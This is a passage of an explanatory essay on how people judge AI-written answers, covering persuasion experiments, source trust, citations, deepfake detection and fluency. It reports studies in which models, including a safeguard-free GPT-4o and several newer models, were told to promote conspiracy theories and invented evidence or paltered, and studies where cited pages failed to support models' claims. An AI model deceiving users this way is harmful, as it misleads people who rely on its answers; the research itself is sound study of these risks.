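Accidental errors are calmly worded partly because nobody is using them to persuade anyone. The usual warning signs might return when someone asks a model to write a falsehood. Experiments with these deliberate falsehoods can show whether looking for emotional language works even when someone is trying to manipulate the reader, though they can't show how often readers miss accidental errors.

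An early experiment suggested that a model's wording can make a falsehood harder to notice. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase or rewrite human-written misinformation, or write its own version of it. Human judges were mostly worse at detecting ChatGPT's text than the originals, even when, as in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, the wording changed but the claim didn't. It isn't clear which change in the wording mattered, though, and the model is now more than three years old.

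Later experiments that let people talk with the model give a better idea of how it persuades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for a position using one of eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which connects an issue to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the two sides exchange personal experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction.

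The number of claims seems to matter a great deal. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion for both humans and AI. A model with no length limit made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a constrained one made about 12.

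Models that made more claims often made more false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. However, the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one test, the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims also brought no extra persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so listeners seem to have treated them like any other claim.

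*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the whole conclusion is false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against. The standard version, used in the second experiment, was about as persuasive in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which the model invented evidence.

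People did not experience this as manipulation. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also rated the model that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model seemed friendlier because it agreed with something the participants already half believed. Ratings in the second experiment were similar, but in an analysis of all four experiments in the same paper, people rated the debunking model more highly overall, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Either way, the ratings suggest that people would be unlikely to notice from the model's manner that it was misleading them.

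Correction worked well in the first experiment. In a second conversation, a model told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who had been at 99% on chemtrails finished at 10%. But participants were corrected straight away, without having to suspect anything or look anything up, which doesn't happen for a person who reads a false answer at home.

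It also helped to tell the model to be accurate. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of that case on belief fell to 4.6 points. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before. Part of the change came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it.

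The fourth experiment used four newer models, all of which now have successors, and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three complied:

| Model arguing for the conspiracy | Rise in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
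| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 88.6% |

The model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but their order fits Hackenburg and colleagues' suspicion that false claims add nothing to persuasion.

A model can also mislead people with claims that are mostly true. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. This technique, called *paltering*, uses true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context or placing two unrelated facts side by side. A reader who looks for angry wording will miss it, and a reader who checks the facts one at a time may miss it too.

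## Judging an answer by its source

When the wording of a claim doesn't help a reader judge whether it is true, the reader can still ask who is making it. For human work, this is often the best quick check. A newspaper's medical correspondent has published hundreds of articles, and other people have had years to find mistakes in them. After a serious error, the correspondent could be fired and the newspaper could lose readers, so both have a reason to check the facts. Readers also know which subjects the correspondent covers, and a good record on vaccines is a reason to believe the next article on vaccines but not the same person's advice on bonds.

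An institution can earn this kind of trust without named authors. Magnus recalls that critics of Wikipedia once asked how anyone could judge an article without knowing who wrote it. Wikipedia's policies now make false information harder to add, so people have a better reason than habit to trust it.

### What the source of an AI answer is

The most familiar name behind a chatbot's answer is the company that runs it, which has a reputation to lose. But nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so the name is no evidence that anyone has checked the answer. Magnus points out that if public embarrassment leads a company to fix a particular answer, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot has improved in general or its developers have only patched that one mistake.

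The model is a better candidate for the source, since it produced the text, but its record applies only to a particular version. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, measured how often the web pages that models cite support their claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 14 models, at 77%, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored higher than GPT-5.4, by 59% to 48%. A user who had learned to trust the older version would have had no reason to expect the drop. A model also has no known field. It will answer a question about tax law as readily as one about tulips, so the reader can't tell which subjects a good record applies to.

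Many AI systems now search the web and list the pages they used, some of which belong to reputable hospitals, universities or newspapers. A publisher's reputation is a reason to believe the page, but an AI answer shows the reader only the model's account of the page. In Illingworth's example, the invented 27% came with a respectable source.

### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Magnus argues that a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to have authority. When we take a person's word for something, we assume that the person knows about it and is being sincere. Both require belief, because knowing something normally requires believing it, and being sincere means saying what one believes. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so Magnus concludes that it can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere. He agrees with several other writers that its output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry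 Frankfurt's technical sense. The term means speech produced without any concern for whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep the truth in mind.

He illustrates the point with chess. Suppose developers train a language model on everything people write about the game, including match records, commentary and gossip. Because the model has learned how people write about chess rather than the game itself, it might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer when it should be moving a piece.

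An obvious objection comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves and found good evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained on nothing but games. Any such representation in a chatbot is part of a much larger model of everything people write, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, and the other material can interfere.

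The argument is a good reason not to trust a chatbot as one would trust an honest expert, but a weaker reason to disbelieve its answers. Magnus believes an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, although the website has no beliefs and no concern for truth. Whether to believe a website or a thermometer depends on how often it is right. Magnus separately replies that a chatbot has no single accuracy rate, because its accuracy depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the system.

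Magnus finished his paper in 2024, and some of it describes older systems. For example, he complained that a chatbot asked for a literature review would write something that resembled one instead of looking up records in a library database. Many current systems do look things up. They are also far more accurate, and firms such as Artificial Analysis measure how often they are wrong. A chatbot can therefore now be an authority in a weaker sense, as a source that is usually right on certain kinds of question. But readers can't tell from an average error rate which answers are wrong, and Magnus is still right that the rate for one topic or version may not apply to another.

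### Testing a chatbot on familiar questions

A reader might test a chatbot's reliability by asking about things they already know. This test makes sense with a human source, because if someone answers correctly on every point the reader can check, it would be a strange coincidence for that person's knowledge to end exactly where the reader's does.

Magnus found that the test could fail badly with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. He asked it about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science that scientists must consider how harmful a mistake would be when they decide whether they have enough evidence. ChatGPT's answer could be pretty good. He then asked how this was connected to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers, some of them by Magnus himself. ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often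 terrible. In one conversation it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name alone rules out the last two. In others it gave the right three surnames, and a reader could easily have believed the rest of the answer.

The earlier exchange about inductive risk, which a reader might have used to test ChatGPT, led it to invent an answer about the thesis. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. Readers can avoid this problem by testing the chatbot in one conversation and asking their real question in another.

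Even in a new conversation, people can only test a chatbot on what they know. Much of that is widely known, and Kalai and colleagues' work suggests that models are most reliable on facts that appear often in their training text. The training text covered inductive risk well but not the thesis, so the chatbot became unreliable near the point where most readers would no longer know enough to check it.

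A good result on the track-record test may mean little. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong model gets 98% of familiar questions right and a weak one gets 95%, while on obscure questions the figures are 90% and 60%. The strong model will answer ten familiar questions correctly about 82% of the time, and the weak one about 60% of the time, so the strong model is only about 1.4 times as likely as the weak one to get a perfect score. On ten obscure questions it would be about 58 times as likely, but only an expert could mark the answers, so the test works best for experts, who need it least.

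Indirect evidence from newer systems also suggests that reliability can vary a lot between topics. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that three models gave in answers to questions from 32 fields. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of the links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. A mathematician who tried a few links and found that they worked would have had little idea how often a patient's links would be dead. However, a dead link does not mean that the answer is wrong, and the model now has several successors.

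A model can answer one question correctly and get a closely related one wrong. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least once on some families of near-identical easy questions. It had no failures on the great majority of them, so a right answer from a leading model is very often followed by another. But a reader could have expected that from the model's overall accuracy, without testing the model. Magnus's claim that reliability on one topic is "little indication" of what comes next is too strong for close variants of an easy question. It still seems right when the questions move from well-known to obscure material, which is where people usually want a test to justify trusting the model.

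### Warning people about AI as a source

If people judge claims by their source, a warning that AI is unreliable should make a false AI article less convincing. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They used ChatGPT to write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then edited the articles to imitate what a malicious person might publish, so the falsehoods were deliberate, not accidental. A control group read a harmless text. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory and, separately, how much they trusted AI-generated information.

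People read the article under the name of either ChatGPT or an unknown human called Alex Kennedy, and the name made no detectable difference to how much the article influenced them.

In the first experiment, some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. The passage lowered their general trust in AI, but the article still influenced them about as much as it did people who had read no warning. Neither a one-line notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes nor a passage praising AI had a significant effect on trust or on the article's influence.

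The second experiment used a longer warning and also tested a debunking, a 77-word note after the article. The note told readers that some of the article's arguments had failed a fact-check and listed common criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Participants who received both were statistically indistinguishable from the control group.

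The effects of debunking and warnings in the second experiment did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that only debunking works. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* gives a more favourable account of advance warnings. It reports that brief explanations of how AI systems produce content, with reminders that they make errors, reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The warning in the second experiment may have had a real effect of about that size, but in the first experiment the effect was close to zero.

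Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warning made readers more wary, but that readers didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws. The debunking supplied some of that knowledge and the result of someone else's check. Warnings about a specific source may also work better than warnings about AI in general. Spearing and colleagues contrast their result with that of Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), who found in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* that people relied less on misinformation after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt what one person says about one subject, but a warning that AI systems make mistakes applies to every AI answer, right or wrong, so it can't help a reader pick out the wrong ones.

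A general warning may even make people doubt correct answers. These experiments can't show whether it did, because no participant read an accurate AI article about the theory.

### Distrust of correct answers

Two German experiments showed people a correct text about nanoparticles in sunscreen and asked how much they trusted it. In the second, conducted in February 2024 with 1,059 participants, half saw the text attributed to a chatbot called ChatAI and half saw it attributed to a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the text as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 versus 4.96).

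Participants rated the scientist as more objective, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in trustworthiness and nearly all of the difference in credibility. The researchers had expected the opposite because of the *machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are more objective than people because they have no emotions or personal interests. One possible reason for the result is a *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines lack the flexibility of human judgement, particularly when a task calls for interpretation. Another is that the text ended by recommending sunscreen with nanoparticles, and people may prefer recommendations from a human.

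Checking a source for hidden motives or poor judgement is not much use for spotting a machine error. A chatbot doesn't profit from sunscreen sales, so a reader who looks for a hidden motive may correctly find none, but the answer can still be wrong by accident. And a system with poor judgement in general can still be right about sunscreen.

The lower ratings for the chatbot may have been reasonable, since participants could not check the text and a professor's title is some evidence of competence. The title probably mattered more than the scientist being human, because Spearing and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between ChatGPT and an unknown human author. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, likewise found little general prejudice against AI in an experiment with 4,927 Americans. They showed the same text either as an AI answer or as an ordinary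 search result. Trust in the search result was only 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale, and even that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. But habitually marking down AI answers does more harm as models improve, because more of those answers are correct.

In the other German experiment, some of the 508 participants saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no meaningful effect on their ratings. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told about the data, but excluding them did not change the result. Ratings were much more strongly related to people's existing attitudes to chatbots, so two readers may judge the same answer differently mainly because they already held different views of AI.

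Labels can also make people worse at telling true claims from false ones, even if their average level of trust stays the same. The Debrief reports on a study of science posts on social media in which an "AI-generated" label sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible.

### Citations as borrowed reputation

A list of references connects the answer to sources that do have reputations, so it appears to solve the problem. References can raise readers' trust, although the effect can be small. Li and Aral showed participants answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, some with links and some without. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Trust hardly changed when the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one.

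Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. Their test was mild, since they replaced only one link per answer, and readers can't tell a broken link from a working one until they click on it. An accident in their materials is more revealing. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about deflation. Adding the links also raised people's trust in that answer.

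Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five did no better than one. Random citations taken from other people's questions raised it by only about 0.13 points. The researchers write in their abstract that the increase held "even when the citations were random", but it was about two thirds smaller than with relevant citations.

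It is unclear why random citations did so much worse, because participants looked at the links for only about 10% of the answers. The analysis also treats each person's ratings as independent of one another, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Even the relevant citations were found only after ChatGPT had written the answers, when the researchers' software searched the web for pages that matched the text. Participants had no way of knowing this, and the links still made the answers more believable.

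A citation deserves this trust only if its source exists, covers the right subject, and supports the claim. Older chatbots often cited sources that did not exist. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) describes a test of five free chatbots from February 2025. The testers asked for lists of ten scientific references on health topics, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some of the listed papers did not exist. However, the testers had worded their prompts to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users may have had better results.

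Rao and colleagues looked for invented web addresses in the answers of ten AI systems, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead.

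The models that Onweller and colleagues tested in 2026 had few dead links to begin with. All 11 of the leading commercial models gave working links at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. The pages supported the models' claims much less often:

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
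| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a claim can fail their test without being false. It fails if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the evidence is uncertain. The method may also be too strict about what a citation covers. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own link, even if the model used that page for only some of them. Another language model then judged the claims, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. Newer models may do better, and some of the failures in the table are probably harmless.

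The gap between the columns is still large enough to matter. A reader who clicks on a dead link can see that something is wrong, but a working link to a relevant page looks like confirmation. Better link-checking therefore removes a warning sign without making the claims any better supported.

In a test by Onweller and colleagues, two models' citations became less reliable as the models were allowed more uses of tools such as web search before writing a report. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked, and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers think the models got worse at keeping track of which fact came from which page as the material piled up. Readers, however, may well take a report more seriously when it is based on more searches.

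## Looking for visual flaws and signs of machine writing

People who can't judge an item by its source often look for signs that a machine made it. For pictures and video, the usual advice is to zoom in on details that generators get wrong, such as six-fingered hands, garbled lettering on signs, shadows that point in different directions, or lips that don't match the words. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* (2026), Furze, an educator who runs an online "real or fake" game, adds the "three-mile stares" of early AI portraits.

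This advice has a sound basis. A camera records the light that reaches it, so hands and shadows come out right. Software for making *deepfakes*, which are synthetic videos, pictures or recordings that look or sound real, has to work these details out. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Seeing Believing?* that it must estimate a face's shape, movement and lighting and then match the sound to the picture, and that errors in these steps can leave visible traces. Such a flaw is good evidence that no camera recorded the scene. That is usually what viewers of news pictures need to know, because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there.

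### How well people spot generated pictures and video

On average, people are only slightly better than guessing at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an overall accuracy of 55.5%, against 50% for guessing. People scored 62% on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text, and none of these averages was statistically distinguishable from guessing. Feedback training, AI support and similar help raised accuracy to about 65%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36 studies of still faces and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. People recognised real faces more often than fake ones.

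People did slightly better in recent tests with newer video generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 62.5% of the time. Their average prediction before the test was close, at 62%, but they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. In a smaller study, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers scored 60% and often mistook real clips of natural environments for AI.

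People can do much better on portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues report that 1,667 adults scored 85% on faces from two generators available in July 2025. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Kim and colleagues point out that the task was narrow and clean, with one portrait at a time and equal numbers of real and generated faces. People may also be learning the signs as they see more AI pictures, though the data can't show this. In the original account of the experiment, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), Kim and Kim call the result a "time-stamped snapshot" because generators keep improving.

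Accuracy also depends heavily on the generator. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators produce new clips from their opening frames. Twenty reviewers then labelled real and generated clips as "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They labelled as real 71.9% of the real clips, 19.5% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open-source generator, and 51.9% of those from Seedance 2.0, a closed-source one.

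The likelihood ratio measures how much a clip's realistic look should change a viewer's estimate that it is fake. It is 19.5 ÷ 71.9, or about 0.27, for OmniWeaving and about 0.72 for Seedance 2.0. If half the clips in a feed are fake, a clip that looks real to one of these reviewers has a 21% chance of being fake when the fakes come from OmniWeaving and a 42% chance when they come from Seedance 2.0. A viewer seldom knows which generator to expect. Looking for flaws also produces false alarms. The reviewers judged 22.8% of the real crisis clips to be generated.

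However, pictures from newer generators can be easier to catch. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before training, people who saw one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, from 2020, and about 78% with GPT-5's image generator. The GPT-5 pictures mostly lacked the signs people usually learn to look for. In a sample of 100, annotators found no misshapen teeth and no mismatched earrings or glasses. But more than half looked too polished and idealised, which untrained people seem to have noticed.

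The signs change from one generator to the next, so learning the wrong ones can make people less accurate. A general course on all five generators lowered accuracy on single faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88.0% to 81.2%, while a course on that generator alone raised it from 89.4% to 97.4%. The polished look may also disappear. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes much weaker flaws in pictures from two newer generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Furze thinks the old signs worked from 2021 to 2024 and would bet that, by January 2026, the average viewer could no longer reliably tell real pictures from fake ones.

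Visual flaws can also make people doubt accurate information. Wegmann and colleagues filmed an actor presenting a lesson about viruses, then made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Viewers found the message less credible when the video had deepfake flaws, even though the script was the same. A ghosting effect that the researchers added without AI also made the message less credible. Unlike news footage, a lesson makes its claims in words, so a strange-looking face doesn't affect whether those claims are true.

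### Signs of authorship and signs of error

In text, the nearest equivalents to visual flaws are stock phrases, odd punctuation and a stiff, even rhythm. They can be evidence that a machine wrote something, but whether a statement about the right dose of a medicine is true doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

Suppose that a website has 1,000 articles, some by people and some by a machine, and that a reader can tell with perfect accuracy which are which. (The numbers are invented.)

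| | True | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| Written by a machine | 320 | 80 | 20% |

With perfect detection, the reader knows which row an article is in. The chance that it is false then changes from 14% to 10% if a person wrote it, or 20% if the machine did. That is useful, but it doesn't show which articles are false. If the reader rejects everything the machine wrote, they avoid 80 false articles but lose 320 true ones, and they still have 60 false articles by people. If machines and people made errors equally often, knowing the author would not change the estimate at all.

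Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer, which puts it in the bottom row. A perfect detector would label every answer "machine", right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for errors would be 1. Illingworth knew that Claude had written the summary of his paper, but he couldn't tell from this that the 27% was invented. Stock phrases are unlikely to help either, since a model writes its right and wrong answers in much the same style.

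### How well people recognise machine writing

People have trouble even with the easier question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants. The experiments mixed real self-presentations, the short descriptions of themselves that people post on professional, dating and home-rental sites, with ones written by language models of the GPT-3 era. In the three main experiments, participants identified the author correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for right answers or telling them after each judgement whether they were right made almost no difference to their accuracy.

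But the participants weren't guessing at random. They agreed with one another slightly more than chance would explain, which suggests that they shared some of the same rules. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a machine with those that were actually more common in machine-written profiles:

| Feature of the profile | Participants' suspicion of AI | Actual link with AI authorship |
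|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 8% more likely | 47% more likely |
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely | 23% more likely |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely | 15% less likely |
| Long words | More likely | Less likely |
| First-person wording or family topics | Less likely | No significant link |

People made some use of the two valid signs but also relied on signs that were useless or misleading. A simple rule that used only other readers' reports of nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time. The problem was therefore partly different from that in lie detection, where Hartwig and Bond found that people mostly used the right signs but the signs were weak. In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues selected machine-written profiles that matched people's idea of human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of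 the profiles that people had written.

The models in these experiments are very old, and nonsense and repetition are probably much rarer in text from newer ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a more recent study of research abstracts, found that readers were still confused about style. Only three of their 33 judgements of wholly machine-written abstracts were "LLM-generated". One reader attributed a machine's clear prose to "a well educated researcher", and another thought a human author's complicated phrases came from a language model.

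In most such studies, participants judge only whether a text is real or fake, which confuses who wrote it with whether it is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) separated the two questions in *Can Humans Tell?*. Participants read short news texts and rated each on two sliders, one for whether a person or a machine had written it and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. The paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants. The machine texts came from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and much smaller open models. Average authorship ratings were almost the same for human and machine texts, and legitimacy ratings also overlapped almost completely.

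Separating the two questions is an improvement, but the results should be read with caution. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison with human writing depends on very few human texts. The paper also states that each of 1,054 people judged at least five texts, which would give at least 5,270 judgements, more than it reports. A smaller paper from the same project, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found that GPT-4's texts seemed much more human than those of other models, but the larger dataset showed no significant difference between models.

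Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show whether people notice AI errors. Loth and colleagues checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency to keep hallucination detection out of a study of style. They created the fake items by deliberate prompting, and their main result compares texts by author rather than by accuracy.

### What feedback can teach

Training can help people detect machine writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. In each pair, a person and GPT-4o had each written a continuation of the same text. Participants chose the passage they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the control group received no feedback until the end.

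The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time and improved as the test went on. The group without it scored 55.4% and did not improve. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, and were then right less than half the time. People with feedback were mostly right when they were highly confident.

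Participants made some of these errors because they tended to assume that a human had written the easier passage, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of the pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption. Frequent AI use did not help, perhaps because people seldom guess who wrote a passage and then learn whether they were right.

Feedback worked here but had failed for Jakesch and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. Milička and colleagues used a different model and showed the passages side by side, which makes differences in style easier to see. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that people usually did better when they could compare a generated face with a real one. A reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

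The training did not address accuracy. The researchers even told GPT-4o that the text didn't need to be factually correct as long as the style fitted. A participant could learn to identify every machine-written passage and still believe all the claims in it.

In a similar exercise for errors, people could judge right and wrong answers from the same model and find out after each one whether it was right. If right and wrong answers have the same style, practice won't teach people to spot errors from the wording. They might still learn which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, and that feeling sure about an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. That would be a good reason to check more answers, although none of these experiments tested it.

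Feedback about errors is also harder to provide than feedback about authorship. Researchers know who wrote each passage because they assembled the pairs themselves, but someone has to check an answer before they can label it wrong. Outside an experiment, people who accept a wrong answer often never find out, much like the group without feedback.

### When nobody suspects a machine

In all these experiments, researchers tell participants that some of the items may come from a machine, a possibility people may not consider in ordinary life. The Conversation describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email, and judged the sender. Some participants were told that a person had written the message, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about the author.

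People who knew that AI had written the message thought the sender was lazy and insincere. People who were told nothing about who wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had. People who often used AI were no more suspicious. When *LLM or Human?* asked readers directly about authorship, they suspected that AI had helped with many abstracts, so people can consider the possibility if someone raises it.

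Knowing that AI wrote an apology matters a great deal, because an apology's value depends on whether the sender meant it and made an effort. For a factual claim, an "AI-generated" label only identifies which row of the table applies. On the invented website, a reliable label would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that an article is false from 14% to 20%. It would not show which articles are false, whether a person had checked them, or which model wrote them. Labels can also shift trust in unhelpful ways, as happened in the experiments on source warnings.

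Labels are also hard to apply when people and machines write together. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that every message written with autocorrect needs a notice. They suggest giving AI text a recognisable style instead. Hancock compares this to a regional accent in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023). Readers would easily recognise AI text by its style, but the style wouldn't help them spot errors because true and false sentences would share it. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the answer, so a notice would be more useful to them if it gave the system's error rate on that kind of question. They could then decide whether the answer was worth checking, but would still have to check it to find out whether it was wrong.

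## Judging an answer by its fluency, confidence and detail

Chatbot users who know that a machine wrote an answer may still judge it by how it reads. Smooth prose, a confident tone and plenty of names, dates and percentages all make an answer more convincing. Smooth prose is easy to read and understand, and people tend to take that feeling of ease as a sign of truth. Psychologists call the feeling *processing fluency* and have studied it for decades.

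### Why easy statements seem true

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, but called the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

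Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and people believe it more as a result. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), in which students rated how true plausible trivia statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. In *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues combined 51 studies and found an effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

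Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know the correct fact. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found this in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), using a separate test to check what people knew and claims such as one that the pleated skirt Scots wear is called a sari. They concluded that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, even when they could use their knowledge. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook later found the same effect for very implausible statements in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019).

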